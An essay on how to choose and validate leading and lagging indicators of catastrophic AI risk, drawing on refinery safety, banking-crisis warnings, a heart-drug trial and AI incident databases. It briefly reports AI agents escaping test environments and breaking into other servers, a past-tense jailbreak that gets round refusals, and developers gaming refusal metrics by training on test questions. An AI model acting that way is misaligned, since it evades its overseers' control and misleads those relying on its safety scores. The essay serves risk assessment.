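# Leading and lagging indicators of catastrophic AI risk

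## What leading and lagging indicators are

An indicator of catastrophic AI risk is a measurable quantity that people use to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is rising or falling. A catastrophe here means a harm that AI causes or makes possible on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Examples of indicators include the yearly number of recorded AI accidents, a new model's score on a test of hacking skill, and the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses. Reviewers use indicators because nobody can measure the risk directly, and there may be no past catastrophes of this kind to count.

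A lagging indicator changes only after the harm has occurred. Incident counts are lagging indicators because they record events in which an AI system has already caused or contributed to harm. They also depend on who reports incidents. A leading indicator changes before the harm, early enough for someone to act. The time between the indicator's warning and the harm is its lead time. Lead time is of little use without predictive validity, the degree to which an indicator's value forecasts the outcome it stands for.

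Many statistics about AI are activity measures, which track how much AI people build, use or report on and can rise while risk does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by over 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. That figure doesn't indicate danger by itself, but it helps measure exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur. Dividing incidents by exposure gives an incident rate. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while users rise from 10 million to 30 million, the rate per user halves even though the number of incidents rises by half.

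An indicator leads or lags only relative to an outcome, so the outcome has to be named first. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human oversight) escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to recent escapes by agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. For someone tracking cyber harm, the break-in is the harm, so a count of break-ins is a lagging indicator. For someone tracking loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, the same break-in comes before the outcome and may be a precursor, an event or condition that completes part of a known path to catastrophe. The count is a leading indicator only if the path to loss of control runs through break-ins of that kind.

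### The chain from investment to catastrophe

We need to know the path to harm to say where an indicator sits on it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides such paths into three main steps: a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts a model's capability as a hazard because it can serve good or bad ends, which makes it only a potential source of harm.

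Three steps are too few for choosing indicators, because most of what people can measure lies between them, so the chain below has eight. The examples in the first five rows come from Bengio and colleagues, and those in the last three are illustrative.

| Link | Example | Why the next link may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and compute | The cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 | The money may buy no dangerous skill |
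| Capability | In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Defenders can use the same skill to repair the software |
| The system's tendency to misuse the capability, or a person's intent to | Criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations | They may lack access to the strongest systems |
| Access and exposure | At least 700 million people use leading systems every week | Safeguards may stop the few who mean harm |
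| Safeguard failure | A user puts a harmful request into the past tense and gets an answer that the model would otherwise refuse | The answer may be wrong or useless |
| Near miss | An agent leaves its test environment and staff shut it down before it does damage | Somebody stopped it |
| Harm | Thieves use AI-written code to take a hospital's patient records | The damage stays local |
| Catastrophe | An AI-assisted attack cuts a country's power for weeks and thousands die | |

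Some terms apply to particular links in the chain from hazard to harm. At the capability link, a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Further along the chain, a safeguard is anything that keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse, monitoring its use, containing it, or securing it against theft. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by chance. The chain becomes a risk model when an analyst attaches a probability or quantity to each step.

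The chain is a simplification, and it can mislead in two ways. First, a near miss is a point where one path to harm stopped, and a first harm can occur without any near miss before it. Second, some paths skip links. For example, when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can remove its safeguards much more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model.

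Indicators earlier in the chain give more warning but are less closely connected to harm. Investment comes first and has the loosest connection. Some governments have used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, to decide which models need stricter risk management. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, which leaves the training figure unchanged. This weakens the relation between training compute and capability, and so weakens any threshold based on it. Capability tests are more closely connected to harm, though a good score often overstates what a system can do in practice.

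### Texas City

The standard industrial lesson about indicators comes from the disaster at BP's Texas City oil refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot from a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

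Eight months before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's managers told BP's visiting head of refining that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". Senior executives considered stepping in further but held back because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that 2005 had begun with what might be the refinery's best safety performance yet.

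The reported injury rate may have been too low, since, according to an internal plan from that same month, staff did not report every incident for fear of the consequences. But even an accurate rate would have misled BP, because most workplace injuries are simple mechanical ones, such as falls. They are frequent and mostly minor, and a company reduces them with rules about ladders, lifting and confined spaces. A refinery explodes because flammable material escapes from its equipment. Those rules don't fix a broken level gauge, so a site can get steadily better at preventing falls while its chance of an explosion rises.

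Other measures at the same site were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, releases of material from the equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%, which the responsible manager attributed to BP's 2003 decision to remove that measure from the bonus formula. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

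BP's problem was that the indicator it favoured measured a different kind of accident. I don't think the figures show that BP should have watched leading indicators instead of lagging ones. A count of releases is a lagging indicator if the outcome is a release, and it rose for two years before the explosion. Similarly, *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) found the distinction between personal safety and process safety relatively clear, and the one between lead and lag "rather more problematic".

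*A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (Leveson, 2013) argues that warning signs always precede a major accident, but that people may be able to recognise them only in hindsight because many similar signals lead to nothing. Investigators studied the Texas City refinery because it had exploded, so their figures cannot show how many refineries had a jump in releases followed by a decade without a major accident. Two details weaken this objection. By August 2004, the site accounted for more than 90% of the process-safety losses across BP's refineries that year, so it stood out from its peers at the time. A month before the explosion, the site's safety manager also wrote that he believed they were "on the verge of something bigger happening".

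After the disaster the Board asked the oil industry for a common set of process-safety indicators. The result was the American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010 and now in its third edition. Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, describes its four tiers. Tier 1 holds the releases with the gravest consequences and Tier 2 the lesser ones. Tier 3 holds challenges to the safety systems, such as a process that strayed outside its safe limits and went no further. Tier 4 measures whether people do the routine work of safety: whether they finish inspections of critical equipment, complete training on schedule and hold emergency drills. For the top two tiers the standard also fixes a rate:

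rate = (number of events × 200,000) / total hours worked

The constant represents the hours 100 people work in a year. A site with three events in 2 million working hours scores 0.3, and companies can compare that score with the score of a site ten times its size.

Specialists disagree about which tiers are leading. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), counts Tiers 3 and 4 as leading. The Chemical Safety Board had classed near misses, which belong in Tier 3, as lagging. *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), puts near misses in a category of their own and says that no defined line separates leading from lagging indicators in the lower tiers. Keim quotes Hopkins as saying that the label matters little as long as the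 indicator measures whether the controls work. The IChemE Safety Centre, another chemical engineers' body, cautions that leading metrics give managers a chance to act but, like lagging ones, do not predict the future. AI reviewers could well adopt the same caution.

Two limitations of the scheme also apply to AI. First, the top tiers have uniform definitions and suit public reporting, while the lower tiers vary from plant to plant and the Institute intends them for internal use. Outsiders therefore see the most comparable indicators, which are also the last to give warning. AI developers likewise hold information about safety problems and internal tests that governments lack. Second, a count depends on its definition. The 2021 revision removed outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1, and CCPS acknowledges that the number of reported events may fall as a result, even though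 the quantity of corrosives released does not.

### The evidence dilemma

Choosing between early and late indicators is partly a choice about when to act. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early on weak evidence may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, that evidence may come too late to protect anyone. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

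Some of the delay is scientific, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in the world. Some comes from developers not sharing what they know. The rest comes from slow institutions, since a major law usually takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. The *International AI Safety Report* has the same delay. It came out in February 2026, drew on evidence published before December 2025, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By December 2026, Régis and colleagues were discussing agents from four developers that had escaped their test environments. Escaping a test environment falls far short of loss of control, so the judgement may well stand, but someone who read only the report would have missed the events most relevant to it.

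The balance between acting early and waiting for proof depends on the harm. With AI-generated scams, more people are harmed during the wait, but cases accumulate, the counts improve and the law can catch up. If the first clear instance of a harm would be the catastrophe itself, waiting for proof means waiting for the catastrophe. Leading indicators matter most for such harms, but there are no past outcomes to check them against.

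Governments can soften the choice by adopting early policies that gather evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to implement such measures, including safety evaluations, transparency rules and incident reporting, which do less harm than a ban if they prove mistaken. Decision-makers can also set an alert threshold, an indicator value fixed in advance that triggers a stated response. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a statement from a Singapore conference on AI, calls for warning signs and thresholds for computing power, dangerous abilities, job loss, lawsuits and cyberattacks, among others. These still need sorting into leading and lagging indicators, because computing power comes years before most harms and a lawsuit comes after one. In a guide for policymakers written with the support of the Montreal institute Mila, Régis and colleagues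 favour relying less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing society's vulnerabilities, so that harms spread less. This approach reduces the need for indicators but does not remove it, since a government with a limited budget still has to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

A climate review is easier in one respect, because governments undertook in the 2015 Paris Agreement to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. Emissions matter in so far as they raise the temperature, and a reviewer who counts solar panels instead must show how they affect it. AI has no such limit. Even the size of a catastrophe is not agreed. Chin sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and SCAI expects people to have trouble agreeing on it. Without a goal, whoever picks the indicators also decides what counts as improvement. Bengio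 and colleagues reported in 2025 that models had become harder to trick into harmful outputs, but also harder to test reliably before release. Reviewers would report progress if they tracked the first change and decline if they tracked the second, and they would have no agreed goal to show which matters more.

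## Testing whether an indicator predicts risk

Even without an agreed goal, reviewers can use the same test to check whether each proposed indicator is related to catastrophe. For example, they could apply it to the highest score any AI model has reached on a hacking benchmark.

The reviewer first specifies an outcome, its size and the period in which it must occur, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that does more than $200 billion of damage within three years of the indicator's reading. If the size and period are vague, the indicator's supporters can count almost any later event as a success, and a period without such an event never counts against the indicator.

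Next the reviewer writes down the causal link, the steps by which a higher score would make the outcome more likely. Here, the model finds weaknesses in software, attackers get access to the model, they use it against systems that matter, and defenders fail to fix the weaknesses in time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) as indirect evidence about such steps, but only if their tasks are demonstrably relevant to a quantity in the risk model. The benchmark must also still distinguish between systems, because once every strong model gets nearly full marks, the score can barely rise even if the models become more dangerous.

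The reviewer then checks whether the indicator moves before the outcome, using only figures that people had at the time. If a government needs a year to secure its power grid, a score that rises fifteen months before an attack gives enough warning, unless the developer takes six months to publish it.

### Hits and false alarms

An indicator that always gives a warning will warn before every catastrophe, but it is useless. So the reviewer picks a threshold above which the indicator counts as a warning, and measures both hits and false alarms. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of bad periods that had a warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other periods that had one.

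Neither rate is the chance of catastrophe after a warning, which is what a decision-maker wants to know. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is how often catastrophes happen overall, with or without a warning. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, and the indicator gives a warning in 80% of bad years and 10% of others. Over 1,000 such years we would expect:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
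|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 warnings, 16 come in bad years, so the chance of catastrophe after a warning is about 14%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer directly:

P(catastrophe | warning) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

Although the indicator catches 80% of catastrophes, six out of seven of its warnings are false, so a warning means about a 14% chance of catastrophe, not 80%. The indicator is still informative, because a warning raises the chance sevenfold from 2%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.5%.

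Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. A warning multiplies the odds of catastrophe by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged. In this example the odds are 1 to 49 before the warning and 8 to 49 after it, which is again a probability of 14%.

People who disagree about the base rate can therefore agree about the likelihood ratio, though they will draw different conclusions from the same warning. The warning in the example would mean a 47% chance of catastrophe if the base rate were 10% a year, and a 1.6% chance if it were 0.2%.

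Nobody has measured the base rate for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a panel of 272 experts, which judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, so the example uses the bottom of the panel's range for any one of those 18 risks. But these are expert judgements, and the panel's definition of catastrophe differs from the one used here.

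When catastrophes are rare, false alarms are the main reason an indicator's warnings are unreliable. In the example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% increases the chance of catastrophe after a warning from 14% to only 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead increases it to 25%.

### Predicting risk and tracking activity

Many AI statistics rise together, such as the number of users, spending, the number of models, recorded incidents and newspaper articles. If the damage from AI-assisted attacks rises over the same years, it will correlate with all of these, and also with statistics that have no clear link to harm, such as the number of AI conferences. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the indicator still predicts harm after controlling for the volume of AI activity.

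The simplest approach is to divide by exposure, but comparing developers with similar exposure can tell us more. Suppose two developers each have 50 million users doing similar things, but one developer's monitoring misses 4% of planted attacks and the other's misses 1%. If the first developer's users later cause more harm, and the pattern recurs across many pairs, the miss rate predicts differences in harm that user numbers cannot. If there is only one worldwide series, a reviewer can still check whether harm grew fastest after years in which the indicator grew faster than use, though ten yearly figures will rarely be enough to tell.

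Growing use can still raise the total risk even while the risk per user falls. But an indicator that predicts only activity provides no more information than a count of users, and people are more likely to mistake it for a measure of danger.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general capability, so a better score may show only that the model is more capable.

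Finally, the reviewer should check whether someone could improve the number without reducing the risk, and should do this before anyone has a reason to try. At Texas City, workers could lower the injury rate by not reporting injuries. An AI developer could raise its model's refusal rate by training it on the test questions.

### Early warnings of banking crises

Banking crises are rare and expensive, but there have been enough of them to test indicators properly. The best-known indicator is the credit gap, which is the ratio of private-sector debt to national income (GDP) minus that ratio's long-run trend. Drehmann (2014) traces the finding that it predicts banking crises to Borio and Lowe (2002). The gap predicts crises because lenders take more risk in a boom, and debt and asset prices climb together, which leaves borrowers and banks fragile when prices fall.

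Subtracting the trend is a way to hold activity constant, because debt also grows when a country's financial system develops and more people can borrow, which isn't necessarily dangerous. The trend for each date uses only earlier data, so the analyst is in the same position as a policymaker at the time.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) tested the credit gap on data from 42 economies with 30 crises. It counted a crisis as predicted if the gap had passed the threshold at any time in the three years before it. At a threshold of 9 percentage points, the gap predicted 80% of the crises. In Britain, the gap was above 9 before both of the country's crises, in 1991 and 2007. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis, and one below 9 would only have added false alarms.

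These economists compare indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so lower is better. The credit gap's ratio was 25.7%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 4.

The ratio is easy to misread. Aldasoro and colleagues interpret a ratio of roughly 20% as one false call for every five correct ones, which would be right only if the periods before crises were as common as calm periods. Later in the same article, they put the chance of a crisis after a breach at around 50%, or one false call for every correct one. Other models do much worse. The Bank of England's *Banking crises and recessions* reports that up to 90% of one model's predictions of a crisis were wrong. When crises become more common, a larger share of warnings comes true even if the model is no better. This model did substantially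 better after 2005, which the paper treats as a sign of how unusual those years were.

An indicator can signal too early or stop being useful before the crisis arrives. Property prices predict crises fairly well about two years ahead but not in the final year, because they tend to slow before the crash. A policymaker then cannot tell whether the slowdown is a welcome correction or the last stage of a boom. The credit gap often passes its threshold five to seven years before a crisis. A test that only counts signals within three years of a crisis treats these as false alarms, even though debt was building up.

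The credit gap's noise-to-signal ratio improved from 25.7% to 20.9% when Aldasoro and colleagues also required property prices to have been far above trend at some point in the three years before the breach.

A harder test is to apply an indicator to crises that were not used to choose it. Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, set thresholds using 13 crises in 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, then applied them to 2004–2008. One version, which combined the credit gap with share prices, had predicted 77% of the earlier crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of only 0.06, but it gave no warning of the 2008 crisis.

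The likely reason is that share prices had been a proxy for property prices. In the earlier crises, shares typically peaked about two years before property, so a share boom could signal a property boom. In the 2000s, shares peaked at the start of the decade and property in 2006 or later. The earlier correlation was real, but it depended on timing that did not last. A reviewer who had written down the causal link would at least have known to watch property prices.

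A version that included property prices did better. At its lowest thresholds, it predicted four of seven crises under a narrow definition and seven of fourteen under a broad one. But its noise-to-signal ratio was between 0.62 and 0.67, compared with 0.06 to 0.18 on the earlier data. Its likelihood ratio therefore fell from between 6 and 17 to about 1.5. If the likelihood ratio of the AI indicator in the worked example also fell to 1.5, a warning would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, instead of to 14%.

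That comparison is somewhat unfair to the indicator. The test covered only five years with few calm periods, so a few errors could change the ratio substantially, and some of the false alarms were merely early. Borio and Drehmann call the result encouraging, though far from perfect. But they ran the test after the crisis had begun, when the importance of property was well known, although earlier work had recognised it and lacked the data to include it. The same reservation applies to the model in *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress*, which, applied in hindsight, would have given a warning for the United States five quarters before money markets seized up in August 2007.

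The property version of the indicator missed Germany and the Netherlands. It tracked only one cause of crises, domestic booms, while German and Dutch banks got into trouble through losses abroad.

### When there are no outcomes

Bank economists reasonably complain about having only 13 or 30 crises to study, but AI reviewers have no catastrophes at all. They can roughly estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate from how often it passes its threshold in quiet years, but they have no bad years from which to measure its sensitivity, so any figure for sensitivity is a judgement.

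*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, describes why models of AI catastrophe are hard to test. Analysts have no records of such catastrophes to check a model against, unlike insurers, who can check flood models against flood records. The near misses that might replace those records are poorly documented.

An analyst can run some checks on a risk model without data on outcomes. One is to vary an uncertain input and see whether the final estimate changes much. Another is to ask different experts for inputs and see whether the same factors still rank as most important. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that passes them may still be wrong about the world.

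The more promising approach is to test the indicator against a measurable intermediate outcome, one that lies between the indicator and the catastrophe. For the hacking score, researchers could randomly assign novice hackers to work with or without an AI model and compare how well the two groups do. If models with higher scores also give novices more help, the score has predictive validity for uplift. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates, so that at least some of the model's steps can be checked against evidence. Trials will become more important as AI enters ordinary work, because real-world data will no longer provide a baseline for what attackers can do without it.

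Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. Because human trials can take months and models change much faster, they propose using past trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores. Researchers could then forecast a new model's uplift from its scores, and run further trials only as spot checks or when a forecast exceeds a set limit.

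Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so the trials must use harmless proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would first require performance on a proxy to predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the relation, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. This is a low threshold, since almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The check also compares only tasks that researchers can run, so they must still assume that the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task.

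They are stricter about trials that find no uplift. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold one. A claim that a model adds no danger should rest on evidence that the uplift lies within limits fixed beforehand, not just on the lack of a significant difference.

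Even good evidence that each step in a chain predicts the next does not establish that the first step predicts the last. Suppose the hacking score has a correlation of 0.6 with uplift, and uplift has a correlation of 0.6 with eventual harm. The correlation between the score and harm could then be anything from −0.28 to 1, so higher scores could even be associated with less harm.

### The heart-drug trial

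Doctors often cannot wait for deaths to see whether a drug works, so they use a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the one they care about. In one well-known case, a surrogate misled doctors. When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythm continuously in the late 1960s, doctors saw that many patients had premature beats starting in the heart's lower chambers. They regarded these beats as a possible precursor of fatal rhythms. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, they gave drugs to suppress the beats for two decades without empirical evidence that the treatment helped.

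*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which finally counted deaths. The trial enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour. 755 patients received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient. The drugs suppressed the premature beats, but patients taking them were 3.6 times as likely to die from a heart rhythm disturbance, and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause, as those on placebo.

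In a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, the surrogate looked better on the drug than on placebo, but deaths were more common. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that in the sixth week, 8% of the lorcainide patients whom doctors could still examine had severe irregular rhythms, against 38% on placebo. By then 19% of all the lorcainide patients had died, against 2% on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against irregular rhythms, and added that they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival. Patients who had died by week six had no heart rhythm to record, so the surrogate left them out.

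The premature beats may have been a good warning sign. A sign can predict an outcome without causing it, as when damaged hearts produce both more premature beats and more deaths. Suppressing the beats then leaves the damage in place, and the drug can do harm of its own. Doctors had evidence only that patients with more of these beats die more often, but they acted on the separate claim that suppressing the beats saves lives.

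The same mistake is possible with AI indicators. Suppose models that refuse more harmful requests have so far been involved in less harm. The refusals may have prevented harm, or careful developers may both train their models to refuse and monitor them closely. If the monitoring prevented the harm, a regulator who demands more refusals will improve the indicator without reducing harm, even if no developer cheats. The regulator will make things worse if developers cut back on monitoring to work on the extra refusals.

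The best protection is to measure something closer to the harm whenever anyone acts to change the indicator. If refusals rise, the reviewer should check whether determined users complete fewer harmful tasks, counting those they complete with other models. A reviewer should also be careful about applying a validation result to settings that weren't tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended CAST's findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered. Similarly, a relation measured on chatbots that answer questions may not hold for agents that act for days.

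### Questions to ask of an indicator

For AI, the test comes down to six questions:

1. Which catastrophe is the indicator supposed to predict, and over what period?
2. By what steps would a change in the indicator change the chance of that catastrophe, and which paths does it leave out?
3. How long before the harm does it move, after subtracting the time that people need to collect and publish it?
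4. Which outcome has anyone tested it against, how often was it right and wrong, and did the test use fresh cases?
5. What does it predict that the amount of AI activity does not?
6. How could the number improve while the danger stayed the same or grew?

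## Incident counts, harm tallies and years without a catastrophe

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI statistics, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Whether the latest increase means that AI became much more dangerous in 2025 depends on how events come to be recorded as incidents.

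### How the databases build their counts

The 362 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report, and human editors decide whether to include it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Editors look for a plausible argument that harm occurred and do not require proof. They group all reports about the same event into one incident. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents based on 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. Most contributors submit a single report, while a handful of people, chiefly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds. The count therefore depends partly on how much time those few people have.

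The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software gathers news stories in many languages and sorts them into events, including hazards that have not yet caused harm. Monthly entries peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

Automatic collection finds more events but also produces more duplicates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

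Adding up the harms that entries describe is even less reliable. In the AI Incident Database, the same search matched 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harms they described rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that were not about single events. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters.

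*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled both collections with a third, AIAAIC, merged duplicates and dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 were only in the OECD monitor. The two hand-edited collections alone would have given a count of 2,872.

Typical entries in the AI Incident Database include Tesla crashes, a security robot that drove homeless people away, an eating-disorder helpline whose chatbot recommended dieting, and deepfake scams, in which criminals use AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. Deepfakes make up a large and growing share. They averaged about 13 incidents a month between February and September 2025, up from about 7 a month in the previous two years, while the whole database was adding roughly 30 a month. Deepfakes may therefore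 account for much of the rise in the 2025 total, but they have little to do with most paths to catastrophe.

### Five filters between an event and a count

An event has to pass five filters before it appears in these totals. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email that tricks a hospital employee into revealing a password, then copies patient records.

1. **Detection:** the hospital must notice the theft.
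2. **Attribution:** someone must work out that AI wrote the email, which may look like any other email.
3. **Recording:** staff must write down the part AI played, though their form may only have a box for "phishing".
4. **Disclosure:** the hospital must tell the public, or someone must leak the story.
5. **Capture:** a journalist must cover it, and an editor or a program must add it to a database.

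Suppose 1,000 such thefts occur. Hospitals notice 800, investigators trace 240 of those to AI, and staff record AI's role in 120. Hospitals disclose 12 of the recorded cases, and a database captures 6. If hospitals disclosed 20% of recorded cases instead of 10%, the database count would double even if the number of thefts stayed the same. Smaller improvements compound, so a rise of about 9% in the share of cases passing each of the five steps would increase the count by 55%, enough to account for the whole increase reported for 2025.

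Disclosure is probably one of the narrowest filters. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the American securities regulator, which requires companies to tell investors about important risks. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. Journalists or campaigners had already made the incidents public, so companies presumably report an even smaller share of all incidents, including those that nobody outside the company knows about. The companies' filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

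Incident databases over-represent prominent events and those reported in English-language media. Slow or diffuse harms rarely make the news. News coverage can also lead to more reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and how the *Guardian* reported this four days later as the finding of a study. Such coverage may prompt people to look for more deepfakes and submit them to the database.

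Deliberate misuse is hard to count, mainly because it is hard to detect and attribute. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data could not show whether AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt. Attackers don't announce what tools they use, and victims seldom report attacks that failed. This is a serious limitation because several of the main paths to catastrophe begin with an attacker.

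### The California comparison

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the AI Incident Database against a fuller record. Every company that tests them on California's public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report the miles its cars drive. Companies that don't comply face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents. The result was unfavourable to the database, but this is unlikely to reflect hostility towards it, since one member of the team, Sean McGregor, founded it.

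The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives this as 85 months, although those dates span only 74. In any one month the database recorded at most 4 incidents, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. News often appears after a delay, so the team also shifted the database series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the shifted correlations was statistically significant.

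The team then ran a test closer to what a policymaker would do with the data. It sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two classifications achieve, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

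kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. The database also includes crashes outside California. And most collisions are minor, so journalists could miss nearly all of them and still cover the serious ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the database tracks severe crashes, but it does show that changes in the database's monthly count are almost no help in estimating how often these cars collide.

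The clearest failure concerns Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months because the suspension attracted so much coverage. A regulator using the database to judge the suspension would have seen no benefit.

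From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, test cars drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat over those four years, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues infer that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so a trend this steep would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate were constant.

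The rate of 1.67 is not comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It includes only events that made the news, and some of those happened outside California, although all the miles were driven inside it.

### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Few fields have records as good as California's, so analysts try to correct the database's counts. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

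They first corrected for reporting delay, because counts for recent months are too low until all the reports arrive. If the database normally contains 75% of a month's incidents by this point and now contains 6, the corrected count is 6 / 0.75 = 8. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and 97.7% of incidents arrived within four months, so the correction affected only the last four months. It could multiply the latest month's count by as much as five. For self-driving cars, the delay averaged 170 days, which makes recent counts much less certain.

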